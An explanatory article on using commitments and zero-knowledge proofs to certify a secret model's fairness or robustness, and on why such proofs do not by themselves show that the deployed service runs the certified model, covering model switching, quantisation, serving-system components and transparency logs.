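# Linking a verified property of a committed AI model to the model in deployment

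## What a proof about a committed model establishes

The owner of a machine-learning model can show that the model is fair, accurate or robust without publishing it. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds the owner to one model without revealing it. The owner then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model passes an agreed test, without disclosing anything else about the model. Cryptographers have built such proofs since at least 2020, at first for decision trees and later for neural networks with tens of millions of parameters.

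The people whom a model judges deal with a website or programming interface that takes in their data and returns an answer. The served model computes those answers, while the committed model is the one that the commitment string fixes. The proof does not guarantee that they are the same model. An outsider would have to establish that separately, which is partly a cryptographic problem and partly a matter of law and record-keeping.

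### A lender with a secret model

Suppose a lender trains a model to score loan applications and approves those that score above a cut-off. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it scores each application, are a trade secret. A regulator wants evidence that using the model leads to similar approval rates for women and men.

The lender could let an outside auditor inspect the model, but *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) points out that the auditor would need access to trade secrets, and that in many cases there is no third party both sides trust. The regulator could instead send in test applications and count the approvals. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes such black-box audits as unreliable and adds that a company exposed by one can blame the bias on an overlooked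 bug. A zero-knowledge proof gives the regulator the result of a check on the model's internals without revealing them.

The two sides first need a definition of fairness that a computer can evaluate. Demographic parity is among the simplest. Take an audit dataset S of loan applications and split it by sex into S₀ and S₁, with n₀ and n₁ members. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, measure the gap for a model h in this way:

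Δ(h, S) = | (approvals by h in S₀) / n₀ − (approvals by h in S₁) / n₁ |

The model passes if Δ is no larger than a public threshold t. If the lender's model approves 295 of 500 women (59%) and 310 of 500 men (62%), the gap Δ is 0.03, and the model passes at t = 0.05. Other definitions of fairness use different measures; equalized odds, for instance, compares the groups' error rates. The choice of definition matters a good deal to applicants, but the argument about deployment is the same for all of them.

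### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in common designs. The same file always gives the same string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that give the same string, or to recover an unknown file from its string. A hash of the weights therefore serves as a fingerprint of the model.

A bare hash might still give the model away. A competitor who suspected that the lender had simply adopted some off-the-shelf model could hash that model and compare. So the lender draws a long random number ρ, joins it to the weights and hashes the two together:

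com = H(h ‖ ρ)

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add such a random "salt" to the weights for this reason. The string com is the commitment. Opening it means revealing h and ρ, so anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with com.

A commitment scheme needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that com reveals nothing about h. Cryptographers define this precisely with a game in which an adversary picks two models, the lender commits to one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which one from com alone. The scheme is hiding if no feasible adversary does noticeably better than a coin toss. Binding means that nobody with realistic computing power can find two different models h and h′, with random numbers ρ and ρ′, such that H(h ‖ ρ) = H(h′ ‖ ρ′). Such pairs do exist, since there are far more possible model files than 256-bit strings.

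### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that supports it, called the witness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of an RSA key, a kind of key widely used for digital signatures. The public part of the key includes a large number N, the product of two secret primes P and Q. The statement is "N is a valid signing key", N is the public instance, and P and Q are the witness. The key's owner can prove that they know suitable P and Q without disclosing either.

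Three properties define such a proof. Completeness means that a lender whose model passes the test can convince an honest regulator by following the protocol. Soundness means that a lender whose model fails the test has only a negligible chance of convincing an honest regulator, however it departs from the protocol. Zero knowledge means that the regulator learns nothing from the transcript beyond the truth of the statement, because someone without the secret could have produced a transcript that looks just like the real one.

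Proofs about models need knowledge soundness, a stronger form of soundness under which a prover who convinces the verifier must hold a valid witness. Many different files share any given hash, so a fair model that hashes to com very probably exists whatever the lender did, and proving that one exists shows almost nothing. Proving that the lender *has* such a model is informative, because binding ensures that the lender can have only one model with that hash.

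Many recent systems use ZK-SNARKs, which are short proofs that the prover publishes as a single file and anyone can check later without interacting with the prover. To make one, the prover writes the computation as a grid of whole numbers with rules that relate the cells, then proves that the hidden numbers obey the rules. The prover does almost all the work. In tests by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, proving one training step on a single image took between 47 and 328 seconds for one image classifier, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took about ten milliseconds.

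### The statement that the lender proves

With these parts in hand, the lender's claim fits on three lines:

- Public: the commitment com, the audit data S, the threshold t.
- Private: the model h, the random number ρ.
- Proved: com = H(h ‖ ρ), and Δ(h, S) ≤ t.

Both halves of the last line are necessary. The first half ties the test to whichever model the lender fixed in com. Without it, the lender could instead prove the fairness of a rule that approves everybody, which has a gap of exactly zero. The second half is an ordinary calculation on hidden numbers, which Franzese and colleagues describe for a test of this kind. The prover commits to four counters, two for the sizes of the groups and two for their approvals. For each data record, it proves that the decision is what the committed model yields and updates the counters. At the end it proves that the two approval rates differ by no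 more than the threshold.

The statement covers only the records in S, so it does not establish that the model will treat next year's applicants equally. This limit is serious because Luck and colleagues found six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable to a provider who sees the audit data early and builds a model to suit it. That weakness concerns how the committed model behaves on new data, so it would remain even if everyone could be certain which model was on the server.

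*FairZK* (2025), a system by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, proves fairness without an audit dataset. It computes a fairness measure from the model's parameters and some aggregated information about the inputs, so the prover doesn't have to prove each decision separately. The system produced a proof for a model of 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. In the lender's statement, a summary of the applicants would replace S, but the statement would still be about a model and some facts about data.

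### ZkAudit, a system of this form

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a complete system on this pattern in 2024, under the name ZkAudit. It goes further back than the lender's statement does, because it also proves how the model came about. The first part, ZkAudit-T, covers training:

1. The trainer commits to every record in the training data, sorts the commitments and posts them publicly.
2. The trainer takes random bits from a public, verifiable source and uses them to fix the order in which training will go through the records. This blocks an attack in which a dishonest trainer picks an order that makes the model misbehave on particular inputs.
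3. The trainer runs the training and produces ZK-SNARKs for it, batch by batch. They show that each update to the weights follows from the committed data and the previous weights.
4. The trainer publishes these proofs together with a commitment to the final weights.

The second part, ZkAudit-I, is the audit. A user sends a function F of the data and the weights. For the lender, F would be the parity test. The trainer computes F in private and publishes the result with a proof that the computation was correct. The trainer also hashes the weights inside that proof, so anyone can check that the audited weights are the ones committed to in the training stage. That step implements the first half of the lender's claim, com = H(h ‖ ρ).

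The costs in 2024 were modest for small models. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision. A demographic check on about a thousand images cost $108. The images were photographs of flowers, because only the amount of computation mattered. The system reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, and it does not protect against a trainer who doctors the training data before committing to it.

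A proof about a committed model can easily seem to cover more than it does, as the audit for suppressed items shows. One of the motivating cases for ZkAudit is a social network whose users suspect that it hides certain posts. ZkAudit can prove that the committed recommender does not rank a given post unduly low, but users want to know about the feed on their screens. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit of Twitter would also need proof that the input data are valid and were preprocessed correctly. These additional proofs concern what goes into the committed model, so they would not show which model ranks the posts that people see, or whether some other program removes posts afterwards.

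### Why the statement does not reach the server

Nothing in the lender's three lines refers to the loan service. The symbols com, S, t, h and ρ stand for a string, a dataset, a threshold, a set of weights and a random number. None of them refers to a web address, a machine, a date or an applicant outside S. The proof covers only decisions that the lender computed for the proof, perhaps on a different computer from the one that handles real applications.

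Suppose two lenders, A and B, hold the same model h and the same ρ and face the same audit data. Both publish com and a proof. Lender A then loads h onto its server, while lender B loads another model, g, which approves more men than women and earns more money. Everything a verifier could examine is the same in both cases, apart from the chance variation between any two runs of the prover. A verifier who accepts A's proof must therefore accept B's as well, so no conclusion about the served model follows from the proof.

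Binding does not prevent this, because it only stops the lender from *opening* com to a second model, which lender B never tries to do. To run g, B needs a computer and a copy of g, but not a number ρ′ that would make g match the commitment. If a court ordered B to open com, B would produce h and ρ, and the hash would match. Franzese and colleagues describe this as a model switching attack, in which the provider certifies one model and answers clients with another, for instance because the other is more profitable.

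Model substitution means serving a model other than the audited one, whether by intent or by mistake. It can happen without an attack. An engineer may deploy last month's file by mistake, or the lender may retrain on new data and deploy the new weights without a new proof. The old proof stays valid in either case, because "h has a gap of at most t on S" is a mathematical fact about h, whether or not the lender still uses h.

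Secrecy makes matters worse. If the weights were public, a suspicious applicant could run her application through h and compare the result with the lender's letter. The hiding commitment and zero-knowledge proof keep the weights secret to prevent theft of the model, but this also prevents her from making that check.

### The claim that commitments prevent model switching

Papers often claim that commitments ensure the deployed model is the one that was verified. Luck and colleagues, whose running example is an insurer with a private claims model, say commitments are the tool that "prevents 'model switching'" between audit and deployment. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) present *FairProof*, a system in which a bank proves to each customer that its model treats that customer fairly. They also rely on commitments to guarantee that the same model serves everyone, which they call model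 uniformity.

Both claims are true of the whole protocol but false of the commitment alone, by the argument from the two lenders. In the workflow that Luck and colleagues describe, the insurer supplies a further proof with every answer it gives a customer after the audit. This proof shows that the answer came from running a private model on that customer's input, and that this model is the one behind the published commitment. In Yadav and colleagues' system, the bank likewise proves from the committed weights that the label it returned is the model's label for each customer's query. Detecting a switch depends on these proofs of inference, which tie each answer to the commitment. Franzese and colleagues state explicitly that certification by itself guarantees nothing about how the provider then answers its clients.

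Detecting a lender that switches models takes both a published commitment and a proof of inference for each decision. If the lender publishes com and the fairness proof but sends out decisions without proofs of inference, lender B goes undetected. If the lender attaches a proof of inference to every decision but chooses which commitment to give each applicant, it can run one model for women and another for men, with a commitment for each, and every proof will still check out. A published commitment gives everyone the same reference point for checking the service.

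So a commitment rules out switching models only if someone checks later answers against the published commitment. This takes a lot of computation. FairProof needed more than a minute per customer on one credit dataset, even for networks with two hidden layers of at most eight units. Anyone who reads that a commitment rules out switching should therefore look for this check and ask whether the company actually performs it.

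### The chain from the proof to an answer

Consider an applicant whom the lender has turned down, and who has read that the lender's model is provably fair. For the proof to bear on her refusal, four things have to be true:

1. The property holds of the committed model.
2. The commitment in the proof is the public one.
3. The served model is the committed model.
4. This answer came from the served model.

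The fairness proof supports only the first link, within the limits of its audit data and its definition of fairness. The second link fails if the lender shows the regulator one commitment and the public another, or replaces the commitment string after an update but keeps the old certificate on its website. The third fails for lender B. The fourth can fail even at an honest lender that has loaded the right weights. Its main server may be down, so a simpler backup rule handles her application, or an employee may overrule the score.

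Because the links are separate, strong evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another. Even with a mathematical proof of the first link, the applicant's conclusion rests on an unsupported assumption if she has no evidence for the third. Some kinds of evidence cover more than one link. A proof of inference connects her answer directly to the commitment, so she no longer needs to know what is on the server. It replaces separate evidence for the third and fourth links, but only for that answer and not for the one her neighbour received.

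The third link also depends on how much the commitment covers, because a loan decision depends on more than the model's weights. Franzese and colleagues make a model fair by choosing a separate score cut-off for each group, and they have the provider commit to both the model and the cut-offs. If the lender committed only to the weights and kept the cut-offs in its website's code, it could serve exactly the committed weights and still approve men and women at very different rates. Applicants face the whole served system, which includes the cut-offs, filters, numerical precision and the rest of the serving code.

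Without a proof for every answer, support for the third link usually comes from an attestation, a term with two easily confused senses. In an owner attestation, the lender signs a statement that its named loan service runs the committed model, and the statement is as reliable as the lender's honesty and record-keeping. In remote attestation, the serving machine produces evidence of its own state, and a separate verifier appraises that evidence before anyone relies on the machine. When the aim is to identify the code and data the machine has loaded, its hardware signs the evidence. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes remote attestation in general terms.

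## Checking what was committed and what was proved

After an audit, the lender publishes a certificate containing the commitment string, the statement, the proof and anything the auditor adds about how the audit ran. Anyone can check the proof with verification software, which accepts or rejects it. The software will accept a sound proof even if the lender built the model to suit the audit data, the proof is about a rounded copy of the model, or the model is not the one in the brochure. Readers can find these faults only in the documents around the proof. It makes sense to look for them before asking what the loan service runs, because linking the deployed model to a weak certificate is of little use.

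### Whether the lender committed before seeing the audit data

Suppose the auditor sends its test applications to the lender in March, and the lender commits to a model in April. The proof will verify, but the lender has had a month to prepare. Luck and colleagues showed that a model prepared for known audit data can score over 99% in an accuracy audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Their remedy leaves the proof system alone and fixes the order of events, in a protocol that they call commit-sample-prove:

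1. The provider commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n records at random from the population that the model is meant to serve, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on those records.

The order matters for a statistical reason. Write ℓ(h) for the true error of model h, the share of cases in the whole population that it gets wrong, and ℓ̂(h) for its error on the n audit records. If h was already fixed when the auditor drew the records, each record is an independent trial with the same chance ℓ(h) of a mistake. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how far the measured error can stray from the true one:

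Pr( |ℓ̂(h) − ℓ(h)| > δ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ²)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.0007, so fewer than one draw in a thousand would give a measured error more than two percentage points from the truth. If the lender picks h after seeing the records, the trials are no longer independent of the model and the inequality does not apply. For example, a model that has memorised the records has a measured error of zero whatever its true error.

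To allow for chance in both directions, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to t + δ. If t = 5%, the model passes if it gets at most 7% of the records wrong. A model whose true error is 5% or less then fails with a probability of at most 0.0007, and one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ, here 9%, passes with a probability of at most about 0.0007. An accepted audit therefore supports the claim "at most 9%", although the certificate may state a threshold of 5%. Halving δ to 0.01 would narrow this to 7%, but the same confidence would require 40,000 records, and the computation needed for the proof typically grows with the number of records.

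The figure of 0.0007 is the chance that one bad model passes one audit. A provider that could submit a thousand bad models, each to a fresh audit, and publish only the success might have up to about a 50% chance of obtaining a certificate. The certificate should therefore also state the number of failed attempts.

Fairness audits need more data than accuracy audits, because a parity gap is the difference between two rates, each estimated from only part of the sample. Luck and colleagues extend their protocol to demographic parity and prove that the error probabilities shrink as the sample grows. The lender's three-point gap, measured on 500 women and 500 men, has a standard error of about three points, so a true gap of eight points would not be very surprising. The proof that the lender passed at t = 0.05 is sound, but a sample of a thousand applicants is too small to show that the gap among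 all applicants is below 0.05.

The guarantee also covers only the population the auditor sampled from. If the auditor sampled last year's applicants and the lender now markets its loans to students, the inequality may not hold for the students.

The paperwork may show signs that the provider saw the audit data before committing to its model. The data may be a public benchmark, which the provider could have had for years. The certificate may give no date for the commitment, or last year's certificate may list the same dataset. Reusing a dataset is a fault because the provider normally sees the records during the audit, before it commits to its next model. Luck and colleagues list three solutions: collecting new data for each audit, hiding the data from the provider with further cryptography, or auditing continuously on users' queries. Dates that come only from the provider are weak evidence,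 so the commitment needs a timestamp that the provider cannot backdate.

Published schemes often leave unspecified whether the provider must commit to the model before seeing the audit data. Luck and colleagues review nine schemes, of which six are at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six do not specify when the provider sees the audit data but suggest using public datasets. In two others, the provider supplies the audit data. The sixth proves that training was differentially private, meaning that no single person's record could influence the model much. Commit-sample-prove does not fix that scheme, because the provider chooses the training data on which the property depends, and the property is not tested on a fresh sample.

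Three schemes resist this kind of preparation. In a 2022 scheme by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to the model, the client commits to the test set, and both put money into escrow before the client reveals the data. A provider that cannot prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. The other two, FairProof and OATH, are the only schemes among the nine that require verification to continue during deployment. Under the remaining seven, the cryptographic checking can end before any customer uses the model.

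### Whether the proof concerns the model at its served precision

Even with the right order of events, the model in the proof may differ numerically from the model on the server. PANDA, a system that Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, built to prove robustness, shows how the difference arises. The property concerns one input x₀. A classifier is locally robust at x₀ if no small change to the input alters its decision:

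for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x₀)

The condition ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε means that no number in the input differs from its original value by more than ε. For the lender, a proof that the decision stays the same under this condition would mean that small errors in an applicant's stated income and debts, even if they occurred together, could not turn an approval into a refusal.

Nobody can test every such x, since there are infinitely many. PANDA uses an existing method, CROWN, which goes through the network layer by layer and bounds the values in each layer between two linear functions of the input that hold for every permitted x. At the last layer, this gives an upper limit on how far the score of "refuse" could rise above the score of "approve". If the limit is zero or less, no permitted change can flip the decision. The owner runs CROWN outside the proof and then proves only that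 the resulting bounds are valid, which takes much less computation than proving the search that found them.

This made larger networks feasible. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 2.9 million parameters, one proof took just under four minutes on a single processor core, or about five and a half minutes with activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) that need more computation. FairProof, the most similar earlier system, could handle only about a hundred parameters. The timed implementation leaves out the zero-knowledge layer for simplicity. Zhong and colleagues expect that layer to increase the times by a small constant factor.

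Each of these proofs covers one image and takes four minutes, so proofs for a thousand applicants would occupy one core for nearly three days. A certificate that describes a model as "robust" without listing the inputs and the value of ε omits most of the statement that was proved.

The numerical difference comes from quantisation. Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers, whereas neural networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions. The prover therefore multiplies each value by a large scaling factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.12345 becomes 123. Every later multiplication and rescaling can add another small error. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) attributes a loss of precision in zero-knowledge inference to this number representation.

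PANDA proves that the rounded values satisfy a set of rounded constraints. A claim about the lender's server requires two further steps. First, the constraints would have to imply that the quantised network is robust. Zhong and colleagues state that they have not established this, because rounding could make a bound slightly too tight. Second, the quantised network's robustness would have to carry over to the floating-point network used to answer customers.

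The robustness result for the quantised network can in principle be carried over to the floating-point network if the proof leaves a margin. Let g(x) be the score for "refuse" minus the score for "approve" in the quantised network, and g′(x) the same difference in the floating-point network. Suppose that g(x) ≤ −m and |g(x) − g′(x)| ≤ e for every permitted x. Then g′(x) ≤ e − m, so the served network is also robust whenever e ≤ m. PANDA's form of statement allows such a margin, because the limit on the score difference is a public number that need not be zero, but there is no proven value for e.

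Zhong and colleagues offer measurements instead. They compared PANDA's final bounds with those of CROWN in ordinary arithmetic. The bounds differed by less than 7% for every model except a tiny network at a coarser precision, where they differed by 12.6%. PANDA also certified every claim that CROWN had certified, but they ran PANDA only on inputs that CROWN had already certified. The experiment therefore shows that rounding seldom destroys a valid certificate, but it doesn't measure how often rounding would lead PANDA to accept an invalid one, which is the error that matters to a customer.

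Azkaban, another system from 2026, takes a stricter approach. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses interval analysis to ensure that quantisation provably preserves soundness. Interval analysis generally replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounded outwards so that the exact value always lies between them. Rounding can therefore only make the result more cautious. Azkaban's proofs are much larger than PANDA's and take longer to generate. A served model's floating-point arithmetic also has its own rounding errors, so a guarantee about exact arithmetic would still need to allow for them.

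Quantisation also affects the commitment. If the lender commits to the rounded weights, the commitment does not identify a unique floating-point file. With a scaling factor of 1,000, for example, weights of 0.12345 and 0.12349 both become 123. An inspector who hashes the floating-point file on the server will get a string that matches nothing in the certificate, even if the lender is honest. The simplest solution is to serve the quantised model. Otherwise, the certificate should give the number format and the exact conversion rule, so that someone with access to the file can convert it and recompute the commitment. It should also report how closely the two versions agree. If the certificate does not specify number formats, readers cannot tell which of the two models it covers.

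### Whether the committed weights are the advertised model

The lender's brochure may say that "Model 4" scores every application. Because the commitment is hiding, outsiders cannot tell whether the committed model is Model 4. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that, for language models, a proof based on private committed weights does not tie an answer to any outside reference model or public hash.

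If the weights are public, the owner can publish a plain hash, and anyone can check the name by downloading the file and comparing its hash with the published one. Luck and colleagues note that the auditor of an open model can also use a proof that requires less computation, since the weights don't have to be kept secret. If the weights are private, someone who has seen them has to link the name to the commitment. For example, an auditor can receive the file for Model 4 together with ρ, recompute com and sign the result. An auditor's signature on com alone shows which string was audited, but not which product it belongs to.

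A certificate is faulty if it has a product name in its title and a commitment in its body but nothing that connects them. A similar fault occurs when the certificate uses a name that stays the same while the weights change, such as "latest" or "standard", because the name may be correct on the day of the audit and wrong a month later.

### Whether the commitment covers more than the weights

An owner can pass all these checks and still serve answers that the proof does not describe, because weights are only one part of a served system. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, separates the language model from the system around it and lists parts that can change the answers while the weights stay the same:

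- system instructions, the hidden text that the operator places before the user's message;
- retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input;
- activation interventions, which alter the model's internal values while it computes;
- logit policies, which adjust the scores of possible next words before the system picks one;
- the sampler, which makes that pick, usually with some randomness.

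The list should also include routing, the code that turns a loan application into numbers, and the cut-offs, filters and numerical precision mentioned earlier.

Camargo shows with a short piece of algebra how much one of these parts can do. A language model gives each possible next word w a score z(w), and the word's probability P(w) is proportional to exp(z(w)). A logit policy adds a term to the score:

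z′(w) = z(w) + λs(w)

An operator that wants the words to follow another distribution Q can set λs(w) = log(Q(w)/P(w)), which makes the system produce exactly Q. Suppose the model is equally likely to recommend bank A or bank B. Adding log 4, about 1.39, to the score of A makes the system recommend A 80% of the time. Q can include only words to which the model gives nonzero probability, but the formula for P gives every word some probability. A proof about the weights alone therefore places practically no limit on what a served system can output. Camargo presents this as a technical possibility and does not report that any company does it.

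Accidents are better documented. In September 2025 Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why the company's Claude models had been giving worse answers since August, and blamed "infrastructure bugs alone". The three faults were in different parts of the served system:

- **Routing.** From August 5, the service sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic.
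- **Configuration.** A faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to words that did not belong, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the answer to an English question.
- **Compilation.** Some steps of the word-selection code ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could disagree about which word was the most probable, and that word sometimes dropped out altogether. A rewrite meant to cure this exposed a deeper compiler bug, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates.

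Anthropic does not explicitly say that the weights were unchanged, or whether the long-input servers in the routing case held the same ones. But the other two faults were in how the servers turned the model's output into words, so they would have degraded the answers even if the weights had been certified. The compiler fault also shows that rounding can change answers on ordinary servers without any proof system. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting.

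A certificate for the model's weights would have remained valid throughout a six-week period in 2026 when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product were the cause and that the underlying weights were unaffected. One change was to the default amount of reasoning. Another, made on April 16, was a single line of system instructions telling the models to be less wordy. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20 after finding that, in combination with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the models' code.

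A reader can check a certificate's scope by comparing its list of committed items with the parts of the service that affect an answer. If the list includes only "model weights", the certificate does not cover the other parts. A longer list is better only if the owner also audited the listed items together. If the owner commits to the system instructions but proves the accuracy of the model without them, the proof does not show how accurate the model is when it follows those instructions.

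A commitment that covers more also goes out of date faster. An owner that commits only to weights needs a new certificate when it retrains, perhaps a few times a year. If Anthropic's commitment had included the system instructions for Claude Code, the company would have needed new commitments on April 16 and April 20.

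## Publishing the commitment and recording changes to the model

Commit-sample-prove still works if the lender sends its commitment only to the auditor. But applicants, courts or a second auditor may later need to know which string the first auditor received, and when. For that, they need a record that the lender cannot change and that looks the same to everyone.

### Problems with a private commitment

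Suppose an auditor certifies two of the lender's models. Model h₁ approves 40% of women and 40% of men, while h₂ approves 70% of both. Each has a parity gap of zero, so both pass. The lender then scores women with h₁ and men with h₂, and gives each applicant the commitment to the model that scored them. It now approves 70% of men and 40% of women, yet both certificates are genuine, and the lender can attach a valid proof of inference to every decision. A woman could discover this only by comparing the commitment she received with a man's, or with a single published commitment for the loan service if the lender had to publish one.

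Publication also dates the commitment. Commit-sample-prove requires the commitment to exist before the auditor draws the records. If the lender sent com by private email, a court would have to trust the lender and the auditor about that order. An independent public record dated 1 March proves that com existed by then. To prove that the draw came later, the auditor can base it on random bits that a public source released after that date, much as ZkAudit does for the order of training.

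People must also be able to look up past commitments. If a lender refuses an applicant in June and she complains in November, she needs the commitment from June. If only the lender keeps past commitments, her evidence comes from the company she is complaining about. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, recommend that firms keep dated versions of deployed models, so that whoever settles a dispute can use the model that made the decision. Otherwise a firm could build a more convenient model after a dispute begins.

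Research schemes often assume that the commitment is published but do not specify where. Luck and colleagues mention that an audit may require publication, perhaps with the auditor's signature on the commitment. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, the provider publishes a hash commitment to its full-precision model at deployment. The lender's own website would be a poor place to publish the commitment, because the lender could edit the page later or show different versions to different visitors.

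### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which readers can detect deletions and alterations. The best-known logs record website certificates, the signed files that let a browser recognise, for example, a bank's real site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how these logs let anyone audit the authorities that issue certificates and notice suspect certificates. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate missing from the logs.

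These logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. Take a log with eight entries, d₀ to d₇, of which the lender's is the last. The operator hashes each entry to get a leaf, Lᵢ = H(dᵢ). It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

- N₀₁ = H(L₀ ‖ L₁), and likewise N₂₃, N₄₅ and N₆₇
- N₀₃ = H(N₀₁ ‖ N₂₃) and N₄₇ = H(N₄₅ ‖ N₆₇)
- root = H(N₀₃ ‖ N₄₇)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing any entry would change its leaf, every hash above that leaf and therefore the root.

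An inclusion proof contains the hashes a reader needs to compute the root from one entry. For the lender's entry, these are L₆, N₄₅ and N₀₃. The reader hashes the entry to get L₇, then hashes L₆ and L₇ together to get N₆₇, N₄₅ and N₆₇ to get N₄₇, and N₀₃ and N₄₇ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log, since nobody knows how to find a different entry that leads to the same root.

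Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it would contain 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, which an applicant's phone could easily check.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries, R₆ = H(N₀₃ ‖ N₄₅). The root for eight entries is R₈ = H(N₀₃ ‖ H(N₄₅ ‖ N₆₇)). The operator supplies N₀₃, N₄₅ and N₆₇, and the reader rebuilds R₆ from the first two hashes and R₈ from all three. If the results match the saved root and the new one, the first six entries are the same in both versions. Once a reader has saved R₈, the same check can detect later changes to the lender's entry, which is the eighth.

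A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the auditor and one for applicants, each with valid proofs (this is called equivocation). People who saw different logs can detect this by comparing their signed roots, because no consistency proof can connect the two. The signatures are then evidence against the operator. This works only if someone compares the roots. An applicant is unlikely to do so herself, but she could insist on roots that independent witnesses have checked and countersigned.

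### What an entry should contain

A log entry needs more than the commitment string to be of much use to the applicant. It should also state which service the commitment applies to, for what period, and which parts of the served system it covers. Two recent standards deal with different parts of such an entry.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of files with a hash of each. The specification comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The files can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a language model reads. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

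The second is SCITT, an IETF standard for supply chains in general. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement that names the issuer and a subject, and submits it to a log operator, called a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published conditions, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing a signed inclusion proof. The statement can have any content, or only the hash of a document that is too large or sensitive to send. Microsoft documents a signing service that follows this pattern.

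| Item in the entry | Why a reader needs it | Coverage in the two standards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hash and file format | Identifies the committed model | OMS hashes the files |
| Numerical precision | The proof may concern a rounded copy | OMS, if a signed file states it |
| Architecture | The same numbers in another network give other answers | OMS, through the configuration file |
| Tokenizer | Determines what the model reads | OMS |
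| Adapters (small add-on sets of weights) | Change the model's behaviour | OMS, if the owner lists the files |
| System prompt | Changes answers while the weights stay the same | OMS, if the owner adds it as a file |
| Serving code, with cut-offs and filters | Turns scores into decisions | OMS, if the owner adds it as files |
| Service | Connects the entry to what users see | SCITT's subject, if the issuer uses it for this |
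| Start and end dates | Show which model was active on a given day | No set field; SCITT records the time of registration |
| Audit result | Shows which test the model passed | No set field; an auditor can put it in a SCITT statement |

An owner can combine the two standards by putting the OMS file list into a SCITT statement, but the dates and the audit result would still need an agreed format. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed model version and compliance attributes among the metadata they hoped to add. The industry group working with them has a similar plan, which OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes as starting with signed files, then adding records of how one model descends from another, and then structured attestations.

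Model signing was designed for people who have the model file. NVIDIA's customers, for example, can download a model, hash it and compare the result with the signed hash. A loan applicant doesn't have the lender's model file, so she can only use the signature to confirm which model the lender announced, not which model assessed her application.

Private items also need more protection than an ordinary hash gives. If the lender publishes the hash of a cut-off between 0 and 1,000, anyone can find the cut-off by hashing all 1,001 possibilities. Short system prompts may be guessable too. The lender should add a separate random number to each private item, as it does for the weights. Separate commitments also let readers see which item changed without learning its content.

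A design for grant applications comes closest to a complete entry. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes that a funding agency sign a manifest containing hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and runtime software, and store it in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. The agency then cannot redefine the approved configuration after an applicant complains. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the manifest, and prefers an independent custodian. This suggests that someone other than the lender should run the log, and that the auditor should sign the audit result.

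### Showing only the favourable models and audits

The earlier estimate that a lender with a thousand bad models might have up to a 50% chance of obtaining a certificate assumed that the lender could hide its failed audits. A log that records only successful audits would not reveal them either. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) raises the same problem for automated audits that run inside secure hardware. The developer may run many audits and disclose only the good ones, so a certificate means only that "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results". Imamura proposes that the people relying on certificates prescribe the configuration in advance. This prevents the developer from choosing an easy test but does not reveal how many times the developer tried the prescribed one.

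Pre-registration would reveal this. Before the auditor draws any data, the lender and auditor log the commitment, test, threshold and sample size. They later log the result under the same reference. If no result follows, readers can see that an audit began and count it as a failure. Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court, and cite drug trials as a precedent.

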